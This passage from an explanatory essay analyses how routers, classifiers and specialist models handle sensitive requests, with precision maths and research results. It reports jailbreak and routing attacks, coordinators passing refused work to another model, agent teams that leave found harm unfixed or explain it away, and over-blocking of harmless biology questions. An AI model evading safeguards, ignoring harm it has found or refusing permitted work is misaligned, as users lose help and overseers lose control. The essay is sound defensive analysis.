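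A specialist that learns to expect warnings might become less careful without them. If the router has 90% recall, this hardly matters, because the specialist's harm rate on missed requests would have to rise from 10% to 55% to cancel the gain. With 50% recall, a rise to 15% would be enough. The same risk exists in any system whose specialists rely on the router to flag sensitive requests, so an operator with a weak classifier should instruct the specialists not to rely on it.

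Research on teams of AI agents provides some evidence for this danger. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), single agents scored 24 percentage points higher on safety than teams did. Most of the gap came from differences in whether the agents tested for harm, discovered it and fixed it. Accounting for these behaviours reduced the gap to about four points. A router and a specialist divide responsibility in a similar way, though they are not a team of that kind.

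The critic's argument is most useful to those who would leave the decision to the specialists, but it gives them limited support. It can show that a detour is worthless when both models fail equally often, but not that the usual specialist is safe. An operator that drops a useless detour still has the specialist's failure rate, *s*, which is a serious problem if *s* is 10%.

### What monitoring adds

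The formula covers one request at a time, but serious misuse often takes many. OpenAI concluded that the most serious cybersecurity risks are best assessed as whole operations or campaigns, not as single actions. The operator can therefore let a flagged request affect how the system handles the user's next one, a possibility the critic's argument leaves out.

An attacker may need answers to five separate requests from an operator that closes an account at the first flag. If the router has an independent 10% chance of missing each request, the chance that all five get through is one in 100,000. If the attacker uses a disguise that works on all five requests or on none, the chance is one in ten. The real chance is probably somewhere in between, and depends on how quickly the operator discovers new disguises.

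Closing accounts so readily would be unfair to many users. When OpenAI tested its GPT-5.3-Codex monitor on a set full of borderline cases, precision was 37.1% on prompts and 24.1% on answers, so most flags were false. OpenAI had chosen to favour recall over precision. It therefore planned a deeper automated analysis of flagged sessions, with people reviewing some high-risk cases. It could then warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced cybersecurity capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

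An operator can monitor flagged accounts just as closely while the usual specialist answers their requests. Monitoring is therefore a good reason to detect sensitive requests, but a weaker reason to route them to a different model. The choice of model still matters, because one has to answer the request while the review is under way.

### Spreading the weakness across specialists

Supporters of special routing can turn the argument round. If a detour moves the weakness to one other model, leaving the decision to the specialists spreads it across all of them. Suppose a service has five specialists, and each gives a harmful answer to 2% of harmful requests. An attacker can present the same request as a legal question, a medical one and so on, until it has reached all five. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them answers is

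1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096,

or 9.6%, nearly five times the rate of any single specialist. With ten specialists it would be 18%. One bad specialist makes more difference than several extra good ones: if four of the five fail on 2% of requests and the fifth on 20%, the chance is 26%.

The 9.6% figure assumes that the specialists fail independently and that the attacker tries all five. Specialists that are the same model with different instructions share its weaknesses, so the chance that at least one fails may stay close to 2%. A person in distress doesn't search for the specialist with the worst judgement, and someone who asks only once faces only one specialist's harm rate. The calculation therefore applies to persistent attackers and has little bearing on how to treat a suicidal user.

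In a service where one model coordinates several others, the coordinator may respond to a refusal by giving the work to a different model, which helps an attacker find one that will comply. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) found that this happened occasionally, though the other models refused most harmful requests. In many of the successful attacks, no model recognised the harm because each had received too little context to identify the purpose of the whole job. An operator that relies on its specialists' judgement has to treat their refusals as final and give them enough context to judge.

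Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, studied coordinator models that had to answer questions from a collection of files, one of which contained false information. Strong coordinators that read the files themselves were rarely misled by several kinds of false record. When they left the reading to a weaker model, the whole system's error rate was close to the weaker model's, but when they left it to an equally strong model, the error rate stayed very low. The harm therefore came mostly from the gap in strength between the models, and the added step had little effect by itself.

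Their experiments concern false information in files, so they are only indirect evidence about how specialists treat harmful requests. The weaker model's error rate was also not a strict limit, because the combined system got some questions wrong that the weaker model answered correctly alone. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves more generally, by constructing an example, that two agents can each be safe on every input when they work alone but unsafe when they work together. If the medical specialist can hand a conversation to the legal one, the operator needs to test the hand-over as well as the two models.

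Removing a router's safety rule also doesn't make the router neutral, because its other rules still decide which model answers. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested 50 harmful requests on routers that choose between a strong and a weak model to save money. One open-source router sent only 4% of them to the strong model, GPT-4o, and another sent 8%. The rest went to Mistral-7B, a small model that complied with all of them, while GPT-4o refused every plainly worded request.

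For plainly worded requests, the first router therefore gave a harm rate of about 96%, whereas sending everything to GPT-4o would have given zero. Of two commercial routers from Amazon, one sent 69% of the harmful requests to the stronger of its two models, and the other sent 10%. All these models are old, and the small models of late 2026 may refuse far more. But harmful requests are often short and simple, so a router that selects models only by difficulty may not send them to its safest one. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can also steer routers towards a less careful model.

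### Collecting harmful requests in one place

When sensitive requests go to a special destination, an attacker who rewords a request five times may reach the same model each time. This helps the operator only if the model refuses consistently or the operator notices that the same user keeps trying. If the model judges the substance of the request, so that rewording doesn't change its decision, the chance of a harmful answer stays at 2%. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of the five succeeds 9.6% of the time, the same as with five independent specialists.

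Special routing can also make repeated attempts expensive. Anthropic charges for requests that its classifiers for biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction block before Claude begins to answer, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks. It chose the fields in which its false positive rates were lowest, as of September 2026. It does not charge for requests blocked at the same stage in other fields, including cybersecurity.

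A special destination receives a much higher share of sensitive requests than an ordinary specialist does. In the four-specialist service, 1% of the day's 10,000 requests are truly sensitive, compared with 53% of the 150 that the classifier flags. The contrast can be much greater in real services. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or one in 2,000, contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

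A model that knows it receives such a mixture can reasonably ask more questions and give fewer details. The operator can train it on the hard cases it receives every day, and people can review a sample of 150 requests far more thoroughly than a sample of 10,000. Responsibility is also clearer. In *Aligning AI Teams*, appointing one agent as safety lead raised a team's safety score by 26 percentage points, slightly more than single agents' advantage over teams. A special destination could play a similar role for flagged requests, although the experiment didn't test this.

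This caution inconveniences the 70 harmless users in the flagged group. The model treats their requests as more likely to be harmful, so a nurse with an ordinary question about doses may have to explain why she is asking. The operator can flag fewer harmless users by making the classifier more precise. When Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier in August 2026, fallbacks in that field fell by about 85% in its tests, and Anthropic checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research. Such a change preserves almost all of the gain from special routing, because that gain depends on the harmful requests that the router catches.

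Sending every flagged request to one model also gives attackers a single target. A trick that works on that model works on flagged requests about any subject until the operator fixes the model. With five different specialists, the same trick might work on only one. But one model is quicker to fix than five, so which arrangement is safer depends largely on how quickly the operator finds and blocks such tricks.

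The ordinary specialists receive fewer harmful requests than before. In the four-specialist service, the classifier misses 20 sensitive requests, which reach the specialists among 9,830 harmless ones. An operator that checks its specialists only on samples of their real traffic would find about one sensitive request in 500, and could easily conclude that they handle such requests well. The missed requests are also likely to be the most cleverly disguised. The operator therefore has to test the specialists with difficult harmful requests of its own, as it would without a special destination.

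## How reliably a router can recognise a sensitive request

A special destination can help only with requests that the router recognises as sensitive, and sensitive requests are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

At the first of those rates, 500 in a million messages contain such signs. Suppose a classifier has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 1%, meaning it flags 1% of the harmless messages. It flags 475 messages correctly and about 9,995 wrongly, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 4.5%. If the false positive rate fell to 0.1%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and precision would still be only 32%.

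In general,

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f),

where *p* is the share of messages that are truly sensitive, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate. When *p* is tiny, *f* affects precision far more than *r* does. With a 1% false positive rate, perfect recall would raise precision only from 4.5% to 4.8%. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

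The rarity of sensitive requests also changes what a classifier's score means. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of sensitive and harmless messages, and it gives a new message a score of 0.9. In the training mix, a message with that score has a 90% chance of being sensitive. In traffic where only one message in 2,000 is sensitive, the chance is about 0.45%. An operator therefore has to set the classifier's threshold using ordinary traffic, because a balanced test set will make the classifier look much more precise than it is.

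The operator can raise precision by checking flagged messages a second time. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 does this for cybersecurity. A probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, screens every request and passes anything it flags to a second model. Suppose a second check keeps 95% of the correct flags in the example and only 5% of the false ones. About 451 correct flags and 500 false ones remain, so precision rises from 4.5% to 47%, while recall falls from 95% to 90%. The slower check reads only about 1% of the traffic. The gain will be smaller if the second check tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

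### What a false alarm costs

The right threshold depends on what happens to a message after the classifier flags it. Let *B* be the benefit of flagging a truly sensitive message, and *C* the cost of flagging a harmless one. Flagging is worthwhile when the probability that the message is sensitive exceeds

C / (B + C).

Suppose correctly flagging a sensitive message does 100 units of good. A false alarm that only moves the user to a more careful, slightly slower model might do 1 unit of harm, so the operator should flag any message with more than about a 1% chance of being sensitive. A false alarm that blocks the user altogether might do 20 units of harm, which raises the threshold to about 17%.

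With these values, the same classifier can be good enough for sending people in distress to a better model but not for blocking requests. At 4.5% precision, its 475 correct flags bring a benefit of 47,500. Its false alarms cause a harm of about 10,000 if they lead to a slower answer, and about 200,000 if they lead to a block.

Human review needs even higher precision. At two minutes per flag, reviewing the 10,470 flags would take about 349 hours, 333 of them spent on false alarms.

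### How far people agree

A classifier learns from examples labelled by people or other models, so its accuracy also depends on whether the labels are right. In OpenAI's tests of sensitive conversations, clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If they rejected about half of the responses, they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance, so they were only about halfway between chance and full agreement.

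That figure concerns the quality of answers, not the detection of risk. Clinicians might agree more often on whether a message shows signs of suicidal intent, or less often when the signs are indirect. But the result casts doubt on whether a delicate conversation always has one correct label. If two experts disagree about whether a message is a warning sign, any label the classifier gives will be wrong by one expert's standard.

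Small disagreements about what counts as sensitive matter a great deal because sensitive messages are so rare. Suppose one expert finds signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05% of messages, and another applies a slightly broader definition and finds them in 0.10%. They agree on 99.95% of all messages, yet the second expert counts twice as many sensitive ones. A classifier that catches 95% of the first expert's cases and none of the additional ones has a recall of 47.5% by the second expert's definition. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change its estimates of how common distress is.

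### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately accepts many false alarms. Its classifiers flag a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so a request gets through only if it looks very clearly safe. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups to explain where the margin lies:

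| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Developing exploits, simulated attacks | Block |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

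A request to prove that a login page can be exploited belongs in the high-risk group, whoever sends it. Flagging the site owner's request is therefore correct under Anthropic's rules, even though the owner's team then has to work without the stronger model. Precision doesn't measure that loss, because it counts a flag as an error only when the flag breaks the classifier's own rules.

The margin should reduce misses, but it is hard to say by how much. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 complied with none of one outside partner's harmful single-message cybersecurity requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. In a programme that rewarded outsiders for finding weaknesses, more than 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a brief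 early test. After the dispute in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon researchers' report in over 99% of cases. That is excellent recall for one known technique, but it doesn't measure recall for disguises that nobody has reported yet.

The downside of the margin is easier to measure. At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. The share of individual requests that triggered them was probably lower, because a session can contain many requests. If each request in a 20-request session had an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 5% of such sessions would have at least one flag.

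An average over all sessions also hides who bears the cost. An anonymous test from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
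| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. School biology questions were blocked more often than virology questions, so the classifier was evidently reacting more to the subject than to any danger in the question. This fits Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology at launch. Fable 5 would have been nearly useless to a biology teacher for lessons, although an economist might never have noticed the safeguards.

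The test is too small to give precise rates. Even with no flags on 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, the true false positive rate could still be about 6%. To show with similar confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, the tester would have needed about 3,000 questions without a flag.

The tester used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where each blocked request returned an error and no substitute model answered. According to the study, one such error can stop a whole job when several agents are working on it together, so a false alarm is much more disruptive than a slightly weaker answer.

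Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### How Anthropic rewrote the biology rules

Anthropic's biology classifier learns from what the company calls a constitution, a set of rules that separate allowed content from content the classifier should flag. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

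The update cut biology fallbacks by 85%, so people could ask Fable 5 to explain laboratory results or symptoms, or to help them study biology, with far fewer interruptions. Doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. A nurse's question about a dangerous dose of painkiller is hard to classify because it is both clinical and toxicological.

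The drop gives a rough idea of how imprecise the first classifier was. If the new classifier still caught everything it should, at least 85% of the old biology fallbacks were unnecessary by the new rules, and precision at launch would have been at most 15%. However, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 85% more narrowly, as the drop in flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. On that reading, fallbacks for biology as a whole fell by less, and the first classifier may have been somewhat more precise.

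Anthropic published no miss rate from its check of the new version. This is a serious gap because the number of fallbacks would also fall if the new classifier let more dangerous requests through. Users complain about false alarms, but attackers who get past a classifier have good reason not to report it, so an operator that relied on complaints would keep loosening its safeguards. The operator has to run the old and new versions on the same set of harmful requests to find out what the looser one misses.

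A drop in flags can also come from a change in what the operator wants to block. With Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, partly because Anthropic now allowed the model to look for software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. The company considers the newer safeguards equally robust. If so, much of the original safety margin was unnecessary by November, though Anthropic could hardly have known in June which parts it could safely remove.

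### One message or the whole conversation

Better rules can't help a classifier that never receives the evidence. What it can recognise depends on when it runs and what it reads:

| What the check reads | What it can recognise | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The latest message | A plainly harmful request | A wish to die that the user mentioned twenty minutes earlier |
| The whole conversation | That earlier message, or an attack that develops gradually | What the user wrote yesterday in another conversation |
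| Earlier conversations | Yesterday's message, or an attack split into small requests | A file or web page that the model has yet to open |
| Later material and the answer | Hidden instructions in a file, or dangerous detail in a reply | Harm that depends on what the user does next |

Research on ordinary routing shows that the latest message is often not enough on its own. Xue and colleagues studied conversations with at least two turns and counted a message as dependent on context if removing everything before it lowered the quality of the answer by at least 3 points on a 10-point scale. By this measure, 58.7% of messages in WildChat and 54.2% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, both large collections of real conversations, depended on context.

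On these messages, a router that read only the latest one was the worst at predicting which model would answer well. Giving the router the full history helped less than one might expect, because long earlier passages could outweigh the new question. Retrieving only the most similar earlier messages could miss relevant ones, because a message can depend on an earlier one without sharing its words. For example, a question about painkiller doses has few words in common with an earlier "I want to die".

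Xue and colleagues' own router keeps the most recent exchanges and a compact running record of the whole conversation. For each new message, it calculates a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of this history it uses. The number averaged 0.78 for messages that depended on context and 0.28 for the rest, although the researchers had not given the router labels for the two kinds. The router's predictions were the most accurate of the four approaches on context-dependent messages and about as accurate as the single-message router's on the others.

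The researchers measured the quality and cost of answers but not safety, which matters when a user is in distress. A model can accurately answer a question about dangerous doses without knowing what came before it, so a router trained on answer quality could learn to ignore the conversation history even when safety depends on it. An operator that wants to use such a design for safety has to train it on examples in which an earlier message makes an ordinary question dangerous.

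Some safety systems add up the signs of danger over a conversation. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) cites a score that combines the riskiest single message, how persistently risk recurs and how many kinds of risk appear. On 10,654 multi-turn conversations, it achieved 90.8% recall with a false positive rate of 1.20%. These rates are close to those of the classifier in the example above, and the rarity of sensitive requests lowers precision in the same way. If one conversation in 2,000 were sensitive, about 3.6% of the conversations it flagged would be sensitive.

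A classifier can be more precise when it judges longer stretches of use, because a larger share of them contain something serious. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a classifier could judge a user's whole week with the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be about 10%. But the operator would have to wait until the end of the week for the result, and a person in crisis needs help sooner.

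There is less evidence about whole conversations than about single messages. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) points out that most safety research still tests one request and response at a time, and does not model how risk builds up over several turns. A classifier with high recall on such a test may still miss a person whose despair becomes clear only gradually.

OpenAI's work on context suggests that the benefit of reading the whole conversation varies with the type of danger. Its training improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, but by only 16% for harm to others. These figures reflect both how well ChatGPT recognised the danger and how well it responded, and it may have had less room to improve on harm to others.

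### Earlier conversations and later material

An operator can recognise danger across separate conversations only if it stores something about them, such as OpenAI's safety summaries or a record of past flags. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began to keep all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It wanted to find attacks that extend over many requests, which can improve recall, and to identify false positives, which can improve precision.

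Many businesses don't want a supplier to keep their data. By September 2026 Anthropic was letting eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without data retention, while it prepared a system that would store the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure. An operator that serves such customers may be unable to see earlier requests, at least when it chooses a model.

Even a router with a complete history chooses a model before that model has done any work. An agent may then open files, search the web or read a company's documents, and any of this material can contain something dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers keep checking it, so they can flag a request that looked harmless when it arrived.

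Checking more material also creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless documents, and an agent reads 200 of them for one task. If the errors are independent, the task has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, which could interrupt it, even though the same error rate would hardly affect a short chat. Rewording the request may not help the user, because the flagged text is in somebody else's document.

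The clearest evidence that a request is sensitive can be the answer itself. A request to explain a login flaw may look harmless, for example, until the reply includes a working attack. According to Anthropic's help page on Fable 5, the company's classifiers can stop a reply after Claude has begun to write it, but the user may already have read part of it by then. An operator can prevent this by holding back each answer until the check is complete, though every user then waits longer for the first word.

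## Whether specialists judge sensitive requests better

Supporters of routing by subject alone expect specialists to judge sensitive requests well, mainly because of their expertise in fields such as medicine or security. In tests, expertise helped specialists that only classify requests more reliably than it helped specialists that answer them.

### Expert classifiers behind a router

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteGuard, a safety check made up of a router and five small expert classifiers. The experts cover the conduct of AI agents, cyber risks, physical harm (including self-harm and mental health crises), non-violent misconduct, and social risks such as hate speech. The router reads a conversation and calls one or more experts. Each expert called lists the violations it finds in its field, and the system combines the lists.

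If a conversation looks safe, the router can skip the experts. This saves computation, but if the router is wrong, the system labels an unsafe conversation safe and no expert can correct the mistake.

To train and test RouteGuard, the researchers assembled GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations from nine earlier datasets. About half are safe, and the rest fall into 15 categories of danger. More than a third of the unsafe conversations belong to several categories. Three language models from different companies labelled every conversation, and human annotators decided the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed. The other 20,133 labels are based only on the models' agreement, so they may contain mistakes that all three models share.

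The main score, category F1, measures how well a system names the dangers in unsafe conversations. For each category,

F1 = 2 × correct labels / (2 × correct labels + wrong labels + missed labels),

and the researchers average the result over the 15 categories. They kept two of the nine datasets out of the training to see how each system handled unfamiliar sources:

| System | Accuracy, familiar sources | Category F1, familiar sources | Accuracy, unfamiliar sources | Category F1, unfamiliar sources |
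|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard with its largest router | 89.2% | 70.99 | 87.1% | 30.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, a single classifier | 89.0% | 70.54 | 81.5% | 19.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B), a single classifier | 88.2% | 68.80 | 84.8% | 28.9 |
| The same experts behind four simpler routers | 71.3–80.1% | 48.6–59.0 | 79.5–83.9% | 17.0–26.2 |

On familiar sources, RouteGuard beat the best single classifier by less than half a point of category F1. Its lead in accuracy was larger on unfamiliar sources, 87.1% against 84.8%, because it raised fewer false alarms. On the simpler task of separating unsafe conversations from safe ones in those unfamiliar sources, RouteGuard and Llama Guard 3 had almost the same F1, 66.3 and 66.1. Combined with their accuracy, these scores imply that of every 1,000 conversations, RouteGuard correctly flagged about 127 as unsafe and Llama Guard 3 about 149. An operator mainly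 worried about missing unsafe conversations would have done better with Llama Guard 3.

Accuracy depends heavily on the router, as the last row of the table shows. With the same experts, simpler routers reduced accuracy on familiar sources to between 71% and 80% because some conversations didn't reach the right expert. That is well below the accuracy of a single classifier, which needs no router.

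The experts did better in some fields than a single classifier of the same small size. The agent-safety expert scored 94.4 in its own field, compared with 80.6 for the classifier, and the physical-harm expert scored 78.6, compared with 73.1. The single classifier was slightly better on non-violent misconduct, and among the largest models it was also better on social risks. Specialization helped most with agent safety, where the rules differ from those for ordinary conversation. For example, deleting somebody's emails without permission is a serious violation for an agent, even though it involves no forbidden subject.

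Mo and colleagues also replaced the five specialists with five classifiers trained on every category. The best of these arrangements scored slightly higher than the specialists on category F1 when the router was small, but lower when it was larger. Specialist training therefore helped only when the router was good enough to direct requests to the right specialist.

RouteGuard's experts only classify requests. A medical specialist that answers questions has to recognise a dangerous question about painkillers and then withhold the dose, and its medical training may have made it worse at withholding it.

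### What subject training does to refusals

Developers often make a specialist by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples from one subject. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's earlier safety training even if every new example is harmless.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, measured how often medical models give dangerous answers. Their test, MedHarm, contains 1,100 high-risk medical requests in ten equal categories, including deliberate overdose and covert poisoning. About 40% are phrased as professional or forensic questions. An AI judge decided whether each answer contained unsafe content, and whether it gave concrete steps that someone could use to cause harm:

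| Model | Unsafe answers | Answers with usable harmful steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (general) | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 Aloe Beta 8B (medical) | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (general) | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Aloe Beta 7B (medical) | 22.6% | 19.1% |

The medical models from the Llama 3.1 family gave unsafe answers 3 to 38 times as often as the family's general model. This range suggests that the training method matters more than the subject. On this test, good safety training also mattered more than medical specialization. Even the safest of the seven medical models in the study gave unsafe answers 4.8% of the time, more often than several general models, including GPT-5.5 (4.1%) and GPT-5.3 (0.2%).

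The study also gives a reason to trust a model that judges well. When Li and colleagues put a small version of Llama Guard 3 in front of the general Llama model, unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%. But the score for safe and useful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100, because the classifier blocked nearly every risky request. Safety improved slightly, but a person asking about an overdose would no longer have been warned or advised to get help. Putting the same classifier in front of UltraMedical would prevent far more harm.

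The results of a second study are more favourable to medical training. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models control of a simulated hospital robot and issued 270 harmful commands, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. They compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts, and seven broke medical ethics less often. The average difference was 3.4 percentage points in favour of the medical models, but this could easily be due to chance.

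UltraMedical was safer than its general counterparts in this study, the opposite of the MedHarm result. Differences in how often the models refused before medical training probably explain much of the conflict. The general Llama model refused almost everything on MedHarm, so medical training could make it much less safe. In the robot study, every Llama-based model obeyed more than 60% of the harmful commands, so there was little tendency to refuse for medical training to weaken. An operator can't assume that a specialist that is safe in conversation will also be safe when it controls equipment, or the reverse.

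Simple tests can also miss the damage. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined a medical version of Llama 2 that refused all 100 plainly worded harmful requests. An automated attack that searches for a string of characters to make a model comply still succeeded 31% of the time.

The researchers then tried to repair the model. They took the general model's average internal activity on harmful requests and subtracted its average on harmless ones. The difference is a direction associated with refusing. When they strengthened that direction in the medical model's weights, the attack's success rate fell from 31% to 4%, and the model still refused every plain request. The success rate of one other attack rose from 1.4% to 2.8%. Their full method changes only the part of the weights most active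 on harmful requests, so that ordinary medical answers stay much the same. An operator with access to the weights might therefore be able to repair an unsafe specialist without retraining it, although the models in these tests are old.

There is less evidence outside medicine. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on security data scored up to 92.5% on a test of security knowledge, but became more vulnerable to hidden instructions and more likely to disclose sensitive information. Chhabra and colleagues wrote 201 requests to test legal specialists because standard tests are scarce. The operator of the four-specialist service would probably have to do the same for its legal model.

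One test of one fine-tuned model is also weak evidence. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends repeating the fine-tuning, answer generation and evaluation several times, under the different settings available to users.

### Roles and instructions for each subject

An operator can avoid the risks of fine-tuning by giving the same model different instructions for each subject, but a narrow role may change what the model focuses on.

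*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that specialists can overlook ethical concerns. In a simulated consultancy, AI agents with different roles wrote business proposals together for ten assignments resembling real cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, contributed without considering them. The researchers observed this in transcripts and did not compare roles in isolation, so the narrow agents may have behaved differently because of their roles or because they knew less about the assignment. The study also did not directly test whether telling a model that it is a doctor makes it more willing to discuss dangerous doses.

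The evidence is better on whether safety instructions should differ by subject. *HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared one general safety instruction with a set of specific ones for cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence. Each instruction is a string of numbers rather than written sentences. Training adjusts the numbers to steer the model, which receives them alongside the user's message.

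A router estimates a probability for each kind of risk and mixes the four specific instructions accordingly. The weight of instruction *k* is

αₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄),

where *p* is the router's probability for each risk. If it gives 0.8 for cybercrime, 0.6 for privacy, 0.2 for economic crime and 0 for violence, the weights are 50%, 37.5%, 12.5% and 0. A request that involves two kinds of crime gets some guidance on both.

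The general instruction was much safer, but the specific ones produced more useful answers:

| Instructions | Mistral: safe answers | Mistral: helpfulness of safe answers, out of 10 | Zephyr: safe answers | Zephyr: helpfulness of safe answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general instruction | 91.5% | 5.3 | 93.0% | 6.1 |
| Specific instructions, mixed by the router | 71.0% | 7.4 | 72.5% | 7.2 |

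Without an added instruction, Mistral answered safely 54.0% of the time and Zephyr 62.7%. With the general instruction, the models tended to give short, uniform refusals. With the specific instructions, they explained the risk and suggested lawful alternatives, but failed more often, perhaps because real requests don't fit neatly into four categories.

The two kinds of instruction worked best together. With both, Mistral gave safe answers 93.2% of the time on three standard safety tests, and its answers scored 7.4 for helpfulness. With only the specific instructions, the share of safe answers fell to 69.8%. It fell to 65.2% when the system also ignored the router and mixed the four specific instructions equally. Matching the instruction to the risk therefore raised the share by less than 5 percentage points, compared with more than 23 for adding the general instruction.

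HiRoute also lets requests that look clearly safe bypass the safety instructions, and Mistral refused only 2.5% of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution. The test models are small and old, and the researchers used single messages, so results might differ for conversations that become dangerous gradually. Still, the pattern suggests it would be sensible to give specialists that share one model the same general safety rules and add guidance for each subject.

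Written instructions may have much less effect than training. Nakao and Takemoto reminded the 17 least safe models in their study to be responsible, in the system prompt and after each command. Violations fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and one small medical model's refusals of harmless commands rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. An operator can't rely on short reminders to make a poorly aligned specialist safe.

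### Who takes responsibility for the result

Good judgement helps little if each model treats a danger as another model's job. People are less likely to act on a problem when others could also deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* looked for the same behaviour in AI agents.

In one experiment, researchers asked either a single agent or a team to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to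 at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, and the researchers measured how many cases each one caught.

A team built on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent on the same model. In a second experiment, on recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap, 3 points. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave on another, and more capable models didn't consistently have smaller gaps.

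Programmers in the sepsis teams tended to keep to the work the manager had assigned them. Even when they discovered that the program was missing patients, they were more likely than a single agent to leave the problem to somebody else or explain it away. Failures to test for, discover and fix harm explained most of the gap on sepsis, but much less of the gap in the news experiment.

The researchers had agents review one another's work, told the reviewers to concentrate on safety, and gave the team a group chat, but none of these obvious remedies worked reliably. The best results came from naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program, and having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. The specification alone raised the sepsis score by about 15 points over an ordinary team, and the two measures together raised it by about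 32. The specification seems to have made each agent more cautious within its own part, though it didn't make agents test more often.

All the models were versions of Claude, and building software together is quite different from answering one routed question. If the lesson does carry over, the router can't be the safety lead of the four-specialist service, because it only chooses a model and never reads the answer. The operator would have to give that job to a component that reads the complete answer and can change or stop it.

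### When each specialist sees only part of the task

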